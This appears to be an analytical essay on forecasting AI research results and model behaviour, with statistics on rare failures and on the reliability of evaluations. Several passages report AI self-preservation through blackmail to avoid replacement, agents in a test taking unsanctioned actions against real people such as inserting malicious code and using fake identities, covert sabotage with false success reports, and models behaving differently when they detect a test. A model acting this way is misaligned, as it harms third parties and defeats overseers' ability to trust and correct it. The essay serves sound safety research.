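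A better forecaster could have reduced the remaining error for most ideas, because the description and the starting program largely determined the result. Bansal and colleagues had two models each implement the same 66 ideas. The results differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation for 58 ideas, and were identical for 25 of them. Some of the error might still be impossible to remove, because two programmers can implement the same idea differently.

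Records of earlier experiments improve forecasts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 experiments on training and running language models. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effects of changes it had not seen, first without records and then with the results of earlier experiments in its prompt. They then applied two simple statistical formulas to the same records. The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 when a forecaster ranks the changes by usefulness in exactly the right order and about 0 when the order is random.

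| Type of experiment | Earlier results supplied | Opus 5 without records | Opus 5 with records | Better of the two formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a small model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Pretraining a diffusion model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Teaching mathematics from a stronger model's answers | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Training with rewards on coding tasks | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
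| Making a model run faster | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

Records helped much more than extra reasoning. On the first type of experiment, raising the model's reasoning effort from its lowest to its highest setting increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.89. Wang and colleagues tested 13 language models, and the weakest with records did better than the strongest without them.

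When it had records, Opus 5 was also more accurate about the two kinds of pretraining, where the outcome was a measure of loss, than about the mathematics and coding scores. This fits the predictability gradient, but the number of records also differed between tasks, and the coding tasks had by far the fewest.

Records from other projects helped less. Across five pretraining projects, they raised the average rank correlation from 0.63 to 0.73, but they could mislead a forecaster who ignored the differences between projects. One change involved Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Muon had mostly helped in other projects, so one of the formulas predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte. But the new project already used a version of Muon, and the change made the loss worse by 0.036. Opus 5, without any records, had predicted a worsening of 0.035.

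These results are about language models, which can read hundreds of records at once and apply them consistently, whereas a researcher would have to remember the results or look them up. The experiment still separates the effect of feedback from the predictability of the task unusually well, because Wang and colleagues changed the forecaster's information but kept the task the same.

Forecasting an outcome is also different from choosing what to test. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, asked six models to propose small experiments based on recent papers, estimate the chance that each would reach a threshold the model had set, and rank them by how worthwhile they were. Fresh copies of two of the six models then attempted all 415 experiments, so the rankings did not determine which ones were tried. The forecasts were more accurate than predicting the base rate every time. A panel of three models, two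 of them from the same six, judged which experiments were most valuable, and the proposers' top choices matched the panel's more often than random choices would have. But Kanke found no evidence that the ranking was better than picking the experiment a model had written down first.

### Researchers who can run experiments

Researchers rarely have to rely on one guess, because they can run an experiment and use the result to decide what to try next. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill in *TasteVal* on eight research problems, such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. They recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote and ran the code for everyone. Language models attempted the problems under the same conditions.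 Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor.

Jaffe and Sherburn define a forecaster's skill by how much computing it saves. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.7 on the seven problems it did not refuse, but the interval ran from 0.8 to 3.8, so it was not clearly better than the experts.

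At least two experts attempted each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn counted only the best attempt, which favoured the experts. However, the models had an advantage because their thinking did not count towards the computing budget and the experts could not use AI to help them design experiments. Too few experts attempted each problem to show how much researchers differ from one another.

The result is consistent with researchers having intuition. The multiplier of 2.3 compares them with a model, so it doesn't measure how much better they are than someone who chooses experiments at random. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems whose results were quick to obtain and easy to check. An expert who can run dozens of experiments in a few days needs less foresight than one who must decide which project to work on for a year.

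### Learning taste from fast and slow feedback

Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of language models, argues in *My Research Process* that people can train research taste, the judgements and intuitions that guide a researcher through ambiguous decisions. He recommends first learning tactical skills, such as designing an experiment, because they bring fairly quick feedback, while strategic judgements, such as which project to choose, take much longer to calibrate. He advises beginners to start with projects of one to five days.

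Feedback on strategic judgements can be slow because ideas can take a long time to test. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, 43 experts each spent more than 100 hours carrying out an idea that someone else or a language model had written. Experts had earlier rated the language models' ideas as more novel than people's, but Kanke notes that this advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out.

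At 100 hours per idea, a researcher who works 2,000 hours a year would see about 20 outcomes a year. By the standard calculation, she would need more than four years to detect a cue that correlates at 0.3 with success, and 39 years for one that correlates at 0.1. Reading papers gives her many more results, but papers leave out most failures, and she usually learns the result before guessing it.

Researchers seem to judge finished work with some success. Wharton's *Why Authors Are Better at Predicting Impact Than Peer Review* describes a study in which 1,342 researchers ranked their own submissions to a large conference in 2023. Over the next 16 months, the papers they had ranked highest received twice as many citations as those they had ranked lowest. This difference was larger than the one between papers with high and low review scores. However, the authors already knew their results, and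 they may have promoted their favourite papers more, which would have increased those papers' citations.

Nanda's advice for learning faster includes working with mentors, analysing failures, keeping a research log and predicting feedback before receiving it. Mentors help because they have seen many more projects finish than beginners have, and researchers can check a mentor's judgement if the predictions are written down. One researcher would need years to log enough predictions for this, but 50 researchers who each tested 20 ideas in a year and recorded their guesses beforehand would have 1,000 outcomes to compare with their predictions.

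## Behaviour: feedback from rare, context-dependent evaluations

The researcher's third intuition was that her new model would be honest with its users. She can run a thousand test conversations in an afternoon, but the failures that worry her most may be too rare to appear in them, or may occur only in situations she did not think to test. The model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, and people may disagree about whether it was dishonest.

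### What a clean record leaves open

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each conversation, and the conversations are independent. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after n clean conversations, set this chance to 5 per cent and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

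p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent after 1,000 conversations without a failure. If people had a million conversations with the model a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. The gap between testing and use is often wider. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use handle billions a day.

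A test that finds no failures also reveals little about which forecast is right. Suppose one researcher predicts a failure in every 1,000 conversations and another predicts one in every 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations would find no failures 37 per cent of the time if the first is right and 90 per cent of the time if the second is, so that result only weakly favours the second forecast.

If a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, it takes 1/p conversations on average to find a single failure. To collect enough examples of unwanted behaviours such as swearing, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 million responses from a very small model to each of 20 prompts in *PosteriorBench*. They also tried shortcuts, such as prompting or training the model to misbehave more often, but none both used little compute and accurately reproduced how the model misbehaves without such interventions.

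Rarity therefore leaves the researcher without an adequate opportunity to learn, which is one of Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for expert intuition. The other condition, validity, may still hold. The same is true for the fire crew in the damaged skyscraper.

When misbehaviour is rare, researchers usually build situations that make it more likely. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied what they call unsanctioned behaviour, such as a model hiding a message that recommends switching it off. They typically saw no cases in the first versions of their tests, so they changed the tests until some appeared.

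This method can produce false explanations. Suppose researchers adjust a scenario in which a company threatens to replace the model, and stop when the model misbehaves. If they then remove the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall, but it might have fallen after almost any change, because they had selected the one version that happened to produce it. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing each adjustment on randomly chosen models and versions of the scenario. They still don't know how well their results carry over to ordinary use.

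### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, security staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* traces the data to a test in which AI agents (models that use software tools over many steps) had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

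Ten of 122 runs is 8.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 4.5 to 14 per cent. But this average describes none of the models well. AISI attributes two of the 19 actions to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the other nine of the ten runs were Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 11 to 35% |
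| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 0.5 to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 4.5 to 14% |

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume the runs were independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it left. The nine Mythos 5 runs may therefore provide much less evidence than nine independent decisions would.

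The intervals also apply only to this test. AISI allowed open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct prompts. A researcher who predicted 8 per cent would have been right about the test, but AISI cannot say how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

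### How the situation changes the rate

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) reports experiments in which the same model's rate of misbehaviour ranged from zero to almost 100 per cent. In one scenario, the model manages a company's email and reads that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him.

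| Situation | Blackmail |
|---|---|
| Threat of replacement, and a goal that conflicts with the company's | 96% |
| The same, with an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage | 37% |
| Threat of replacement only | 86% |
| Neither | 0% |

In another scenario, the model could leak secret documents to a competitor. Claude Opus 4 did so in 2 per cent of runs when instructed to put ethical principles first and in 84 per cent when instructed to promote individual autonomy.

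Anthropic had revised the prompts to make misbehaviour more likely and removed most of the harmless ways for the model to pursue its goal. The 96 per cent blackmail rate therefore does not estimate how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use, and Anthropic knew of no real case.

No single percentage in the table is Claude Opus 4's tendency to blackmail. A disposition is better described as a function, which gives a probability of the behaviour for each situation. The overall rate in public use also depends on how often each situation comes up:

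overall rate = Σ wₛ × rₛ,

where rₛ is the rate of misbehaviour in situation s and wₛ is the share of conversations in which that situation arises. Suppose the model blackmails in 96 per cent of situations like the first one in the table and never in any other. If one conversation in a million is like that, a million daily uses would produce about one case of blackmail a day. If one in a thousand is, they would produce 960. Tests can estimate rₛ, but they don't reveal wₛ, which changes as people find new uses for a model.

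A function can still be regular enough to learn. Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features of 11 scenarios, such as whether the model's goal conflicted with people's wishes and whether anyone would review its actions. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models and fitted the formula

P(unsanctioned behaviour) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂))),

where b is a baseline for a given model and scenario and each c is the effect of one feature. The features have about 7.4 million possible combinations, far too many to test one by one. If their effects add up as the formula assumes, however, about 40 numbers and a baseline are enough to describe them all.

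Some features of a scenario were useful cues to how a model would behave. When giving the model a goal, or a goal that conflicted with people's wishes, had a clear effect, it was in the expected direction 92 per cent of the time. Other cues would have misled a researcher who learned them from one company's models and applied them to another's. For example, adding irrelevant material to a scenario made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's less, and made almost no difference to Google's.

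Behaviour can be predictable even when it depends on context. In lens-model terms, R_e is low for a forecaster who knows only which model people will use, and higher for one who also knows the situation. But to learn which features of a situation matter, a forecaster needs outcomes from many situations, and a thousand runs of one scenario cover only one.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that models mentioned being tested more often as training with rewards went on. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) points out that the increase was large even after training meant to improve capabilities, which included nothing directed against scheming. Anthropic's models show a similar trend. According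 to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10 to 15 per cent of behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for earlier models.

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In 500 runs of a version of the blackmail scenario, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before acting. The model blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being evaluated. Anthropic did not assign these conclusions at random, so a run already heading towards blackmail may have been more likely to include the claim that the situation was real. Anthropic also cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

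Experiments that add or remove evaluation awareness are better evidence, and their results are mixed. Heidari and colleagues review several such experiments. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned an evaluation, while Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found only limited effects on open-weight models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress mentions of testing. This made harmful actions more likely in some cases.

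The effect can also differ in direction between models. In *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, an independent author reports telling models that safety researchers were about to review their answers. Claude Opus 4.7 then refused harmful requests less often, by about 34 percentage points, while Qwen3-235B refused them more often, by 22 points. The work is not peer reviewed, but if it is right, researchers can't correct for awareness by adding a fixed amount to every test result.

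She can't rely on models to mention it either. Heidari and colleagues applied a simple formula to the internal activity of six open-weight models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, they could use the formula to distinguish the two more than 70 per cent of the time in every model. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which answers did. The formula may have detected the style of benchmark questions rather than anything like a belief about being tested, so this is only weak evidence of hidden awareness.

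Evaluation awareness can make an environment wicked in Hogarth's sense, because what researchers learn from tests may not hold when the public uses the model. More runs would give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests, but would not make the tests more representative of public use. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to judge whether one leading model was misaligned, because its outputs mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

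### Who decides what counts as deception

A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but deciding whether a model deceived anyone requires reading a transcript. When there are thousands of transcripts, another language model usually reads them. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and a search for particular strings of text. A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), used GPT-5.5 to sort each run into a category such as "covert sabotage", and notes that its intervals don't account for any errors GPT-5.5 made.

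Järviniemi and colleagues gave their judges an exact description of the behaviour to look for and revised it until the judges rarely disagreed with the research team. This shows that the judges applied the team's definition, but other people might not accept it. In one scenario, a user asks a model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase, and failing to send it counts as unsanctioned. Recent Claude models often failed to send it when their goals conflicted with people's. The team read the transcripts and found that the models had often asked the user for clarification first, which may be reasonable.

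The same judge can also give very different ratings when the marking scheme changes. Heidari and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate how strongly a model's output showed awareness of the test, once from 0 to 3 and once from 0 to 100. For fully trained versions of the open model Olmo, it found some sign of awareness in about 3 to 6 per cent of outputs on the short scale and 57 to 67 per cent on the long one. The short scale came with an instruction to choose the lower category when in doubt, which may explain part of the gap.

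The two sets of ratings agreed for only 37 to 47 per cent of these outputs. Statisticians correct such figures for lucky matches with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and here it was between 0.03 and 0.06. For versions of Olmo that had only been pretrained, the ratings agreed for 86 to 91 per cent of outputs, but kappa was still only about 0.09. Nearly all of those outputs got a zero on both scales, so the ratings would have matched most of the time even if they were unrelated. High agreement about a rare behaviour can therefore be very weak evidence that the ratings are reliable. These ratings concern awareness of a test, and judges may agree better about blackmail, which is easier to recognise.

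Small errors matter more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model deceives users in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and a judge catches every case but wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest conversations. Among 10,000 transcripts, the judge would flag 10 real cases and about 100 false ones, so the apparent rate would be eleven times the true one. People could correct this by reading the 110 flagged transcripts, as long as they agreed on what counts as deception.

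They may disagree, because whether something is deception usually depends on what the deceiver believes. AISI is unsure to what extent its agents believed they were in a fictional test. An agent that invents a false identity in what it believes is a game gives weaker evidence about its honesty towards users than one that knows it is misleading a real person. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called the behaviour "potentially deceptive".

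People disagree about how to judge some behaviour, but other transcripts are much clearer. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment, secretly replaced the data with zeros and reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted the change only when a simulated colleague asked directly. Almost everyone would call this deception.

### Failures that nobody gets to see

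Developers try not to release models that behave badly, so they lose some of the feedback on forecasts about how those models would behave in public. Suppose a laboratory shelves a model because the model went beyond its instructions in internal tests. One researcher had predicted that it would do this in 1 of every 1,000 public uses, and another had predicted 1 in 100,000. They won't learn whose prediction was closer unless the laboratory releases the model after all.

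The laboratory can still check forecasts of the internal test results, but it cannot check how well those results would have predicted the model's behaviour in public. Similarly, the admissions officer never saw how the students she rejected would have done. The gain in safety may well justify losing this feedback.

Repairs have a similar effect. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing blackmail in its original tests. A 2025 prediction that later Claude models would blackmail as often would probably have been wrong, partly because the published results gave Anthropic a reason to change the models. A low score after such a repair is hard to interpret, because the developer may have reduced the model's general tendency to blackmail or only changed its response to familiar scenarios.

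New scenarios can help distinguish these possibilities, though Lynch and colleagues also found theirs by looking for failures. In the sabotage simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in 1 of 20, while ten other models did so in none of their 200 runs combined. Several of those ten interfered without permission but told the team, including Claude Opus 4.6, which did so in 13 of its 20 runs.

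AISI stopped all related evaluations within an hour of the alert and is introducing tighter internet controls and live monitoring. These precautions are sensible, but because of them nobody is likely to repeat the 122 runs under the same conditions and find out whether 8 per cent was typical.

### Common behaviours

Some behaviour gives much better feedback. Users can see when a chatbot refuses a harmless request or praises a poor essay, and millions of people use chatbots. Researchers can also measure these tendencies quickly. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* studied refusals in 32,170 runs. To measure flattery, a researcher could ask a model to mark the same weak essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the marks.

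The table shows how the number of runs needed depends on how common a behaviour is. If the behaviour occurs at rate p, a standard error of p/4 requires 16(1 − p)/p runs, which is the number in the last column.

| True rate | Runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one case | Runs to measure the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | about 40 |
| 1% | about 300 | about 1,600 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 160,000 |

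The opposite shifts in refusals by Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-235B suggest that context still matters for common behaviours, but it is practical to study these behaviours in many contexts. Measuring a behaviour with a rate near 30 per cent in 50 different situations would take about 2,000 runs. Doing the same for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs would take 8 million.

Developers can also count refusals in real conversations to check whether models refuse more or less often when tested. Flattery is harder to count because users who enjoy it may not report it and may even rate it highly. Researchers who rely on those ratings could wrongly conclude that flattering responses are better, even with a great deal of feedback.

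Dishonest behaviour can be common or rare. If a model falsely claims in 4 per cent of runs that it repaired a program, a researcher can measure that rate the same day with about 400 runs. She could forecast the rate for every new version of the model and learn from her errors. If the same model would secretly sabotage a project once in a million conversations, she could run 400 tests a day for three years and probably still see no sabotage.

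## Forecasts of behaviour that failed, and forecasts trained on many outcomes

If researchers predict models' behaviour poorly because they have seen too few outcomes, a forecaster who has seen thousands should do better. Two groups have tested versions of this idea. One fine-tuned models many times and recorded what changed, and the other got more information out of each test. A well-known 2025 result shows how experts did without such help.

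### A result that surprised experts

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of insecure code. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, for instance by encouraging users to harm themselves or stating that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly flawed data.

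Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that Betley's group surveyed experts before publishing and found that the result was "highly unexpected". Turner and colleagues do not report who answered, or whether the experts gave probabilities or rated their surprise. A rating of surprise is weaker evidence than a probability, because people who suspect that a result is real tend to find it more obvious than they would have beforehand. But this hindsight would have lowered the surprise that the experts reported, so it can't explain why they found the result so unexpected.

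Selection is a bigger problem, because researchers are most likely to run such a survey when they have found something striking. Suppose a well-calibrated expert gives each of 50 experiments a 2 per cent chance of a bizarre outcome. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will turn out bizarre, and that is the one people will ask her about. The survey is good evidence that experts did not foresee this result, but it gives no estimate of how often they are wrong about fine-tuning.

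Some people replied that they had expected something like it. One argued on a forum that training was always going to generalise in strange ways, and that developers could be confident only of not getting what they wanted. This may be right, but almost any odd result would confirm it, just as many different events would confirm a forecast that relations between two countries will "deteriorate". Another participant pointed out that the models behaved like cartoon villains rather than becoming alien or inscrutable. Few people seem to have predicted that more specific pattern.

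Others doubted that there was much to predict. A reader commenting on Turner and colleagues' post noted that GPT-4o misbehaved in 20 per cent of answers to questions Betley's group had selected, but in only 5.7 per cent of answers to questions fixed in advance. A version of GPT-4o trained to accept harmful requests misbehaved in 5.2 per cent of answers to the same questions. The open model Qwen-Coder-32B misbehaved in about 6 per cent of answers, and a third of its answers were incoherent.

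Turner and colleagues then produced a much larger effect. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous extreme-sports advice. Qwen-32B then gave misaligned answers to 18 to 39 per cent of unrelated questions, and under 1 per cent of its answers were incoherent. All nine models they tried, from three families, showed the effect with all three datasets. The sceptical reader objected that bad medical advice is closer to bad relationship advice than code is to conversation. Turner and colleagues replied that a model had generalised a long way if it had learned to recommend the wrong vitamin and then advised users to start a pyramid scheme.

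Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports fine-tuning models on harmless but unusual preferences, one set aesthetic and the other scatological. By the usual criteria, 5.9 and 4.5 per cent of the coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 4.0 per cent in an earlier study that used misaligned code. *Position* concludes that malicious data is not necessary to produce such answers. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues that some of what researchers count as emergent misalignment is not emergent. If a model trained on risky financial advice gives more of it when asked for its greatest wish, it has applied its training too broadly, but its general character may not have changed.

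A forecaster in early 2025 would therefore have needed to specify the data, the model, the questions and the threshold before anyone could score her prediction. But the phenomenon became fairly regular once researchers knew what to look for. Within months, Turner and colleagues could produce it deliberately in model after model, which suggests that usable cues existed and that experts had not had the chance to learn them.

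### Five thousand questions about fine-tuning

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) made forecasting behaviour a problem with many outcomes by using more than 5,000 questions. Each question specifies a model, a dataset and one of 16 failure modes, such as deception, flattery or resisting shutdown. The forecaster gives a probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will meaningfully increase that failure.

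The study used 17 models and 32 datasets. Ten datasets each contain subtle examples of one fault in one field, such as financial answers that hide uncertainty or deliberately poor coding help. Six contain sound answers on subjects such as astronomy. The remaining 16 come from two real training collections, and most of these datasets contain 10, 25 or 50 per cent faulty examples.

Chen and colleagues tested each model before and after fine-tuning on 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode, sampling 20 answers to each question. Exactly one of the four options in each question was misaligned. They counted the failure as having emerged if the model chose that option significantly more often after fine-tuning and the increase was larger than sound data normally produced in the same model. The second condition matters because 4,000 answers are enough to detect a shift of half a percentage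 point, which hardly affects behaviour.

The test used the five most capable models and nine datasets, none of which the trained forecasters had learned from. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 test questions, or 22 per cent. Always predicting no failure would be right 78 per cent of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure. Chen and colleagues mainly used AUROC, which measures how well a forecaster ranks cases. It is the probability that the forecaster gave a higher chance of failure to a random case in which the failure emerged than to a random case in which it did not, with ties counting as half. A forecaster who guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The test has 95 × 331 = 31,445 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.80 means ranking about 25,000 of them correctly.

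| Forecaster | Past outcomes it could use | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 17 leading language models | None | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| Three leading models | Results of training weaker models on the same dataset | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| The open model Inkling, fine-tuned to forecast | About 3,200 labelled questions | 0.68 (0.55 before) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with four signals | How often each failure had emerged before | 0.785 |
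| A formula with the same four signals | Over 2,300 labelled questions | 0.80 |

Leading models could not do the task well from general knowledge. The best of the 17, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.65, and the five test models scored 0.45 when they predicted their own changes, slightly worse than guessing. Past outcomes helped every forecaster that received them. The second row shows this most simply, because the same three models had scored only 0.57 to 0.64 before they were given the weaker models' results. Most of the gain came from the first result in the list, which suggests that a dataset's effect on one model is a good guide to its effect on another.

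Chen and colleagues did not test any people, so experienced researchers might beat all of these forecasters, though the survey about insecure code gives little reason to expect it.

### Four signals and a formula

The most accurate forecaster was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted cues and converts the total into a probability. It used four cues, all available before the model is trained:

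- α, how often this failure emerged in past fine-tuning runs;
- γ, a language model's rating of how consistently the dataset pushes towards this failure;
- B, the highest such rating the dataset received for any of the 16 failures;
- b, how often the model already chose the misaligned option.

With each cue measured in standard deviations from its average, the fitted formula was

P(failure emerges) = 1 / (1 + exp(1.97 − 0.96α + 0.50γ − 2.40B + 0.19b)).

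When all four cues are average, the forecast is 12 per cent. If the dataset is one standard deviation worse than average on both γ and B, the forecast rises to 48 per cent. If the failure also emerges more often than most, with α at 1, the forecast reaches 71 per cent. B is the largest of the γ ratings, so the two nearly always rise together, and leaving γ out made the forecasts no worse. The negative effect of γ therefore does not mean that targeted data is safer.

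B matters so much because flawed data rarely causes just one problem. Datasets with a high B tended to produce many kinds of failure (a correlation of 0.79). This is the same pattern as emergent misalignment, where experts were surprised that insecure code could make a model hostile to humanity. The formula uses the pattern as a cue, with broad damage as the normal result of consistently bad data.

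When Chen and colleagues put the four signals in GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt, it ranked cases almost as well as the formula did, but its probabilities were much less accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the failure emerged and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The formula scored 0.134 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.206, which is worse than the 0.174 it would have scored by always answering 25 per cent, roughly the rate in the training data. GPT-5.6 Sol had no past cases to adjust its percentages against, and it had not been told exactly how large an increase had to be to count.

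The result fits the lens model. Most of the ranking skill came from having the right cues, and the formula added sensible, consistent weights. A researcher who knew the four signals might do well too, particularly if she could check her early forecasts against the outcomes.

The headline figure of 0.80 needs careful interpretation because α alone reached 0.71. That was better than any of the leading models working from general knowledge, but only because some failures are common and others rare. α is identical for every dataset when the questions concern the same failure, so it scored exactly 0.5 on those questions. A developer choosing between datasets needs to know which one is dangerous, and a forecaster has to read the data to predict that. Adding the ratings of the dataset raised the average AUROC within a failure mode from 0.70 to 0.80.

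The formula was much worse at distinguishing between models. Three of its four cues are the same for every model, and the fourth had little effect. The formula mainly estimates how hazardous a dataset is, which may be all a developer needs when screening data. But it could not help the researcher from the first section decide which of two laboratories' models would react worse to the same training.

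There were also fewer independent outcomes than questions, because a dataset that corrupts a model often changes the answers to a dozen questions at once. The 2,336 training questions came from 154 fine-tuning runs on 20 datasets, and the 426 test questions from 27 runs on nine datasets. When Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with 200 different random divisions of the models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, a much wider spread than the standard error of 0.03 on the main result. The formula still beat guessing in every division. Adding training questions stopped helping after about 1,000, perhaps because the extra questions covered few new datasets.

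The study covers only fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. The five test models were stronger than those in the training set but weaker than the models making the forecasts, so the test does not show that the formula would work on a laboratory's next flagship model.

### Turning a rare event into a number

Fine-tuning can make a failure common enough to count. When a failure stays rare, a thousand conversations without it reveal very little, as the rule of three shows, because each one yields only a yes or a no. Jones and colleagues get more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both get a harmless answer, although one would produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the other once in a billion.

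Researchers can measure such small probabilities without billions of attempts if the unwanted behaviour is one particular sentence, such as an instruction for making a dangerous chemical. They can get that sentence's probability directly from the model, with a single calculation per query.

Jones and colleagues then look only at the most dangerous queries, because they account for much of the risk. They convert each probability p into a score,

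ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which stretches out the tiny probabilities so that they can be compared. The theory of extreme values suggests that, for many distributions, the highest scores follow a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b,

where ψ is the score that one query in n exceeds, and a and b are constants. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to larger values of n.

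Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. One query in 100 has a probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. For simplicity, she draws the line through these two points instead of ten, which gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. For 100,000 queries, ln(1/n) is −11.5, so ψ is −1.41. Reversing the transformation gives p = exp(−exp(1.41)), or about 1.7 per cent.

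| Number of queries, n | −ln p | Score ψ | Probability for the most dangerous query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

If the developer had asked each of the 1,000 queries once, she would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers. The forecast is that among 100,000 users, one would probably ask a question that would get a harmful answer within about 60 attempts.

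Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against real results for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk from the most dangerous of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86 per cent of cases involving dangerous substances. Across all their settings, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close. In a safety test, underestimating the risk is usually worse than overestimating it. Their method underestimated it 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

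They also predicted how often models would choose to seek power or avoid being switched off, across 100,000 sets of instructions. Their predictions of the highest probability of such a choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, the average error rose to 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

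This is good evidence that rare behaviour can be regular enough to forecast. It also shows that feedback density depends partly on what researchers choose to measure. However, the method assumes that test queries and public queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users find new uses for a model or change their questions until one works, and fitting cannot correct for kinds of question missing from the test.

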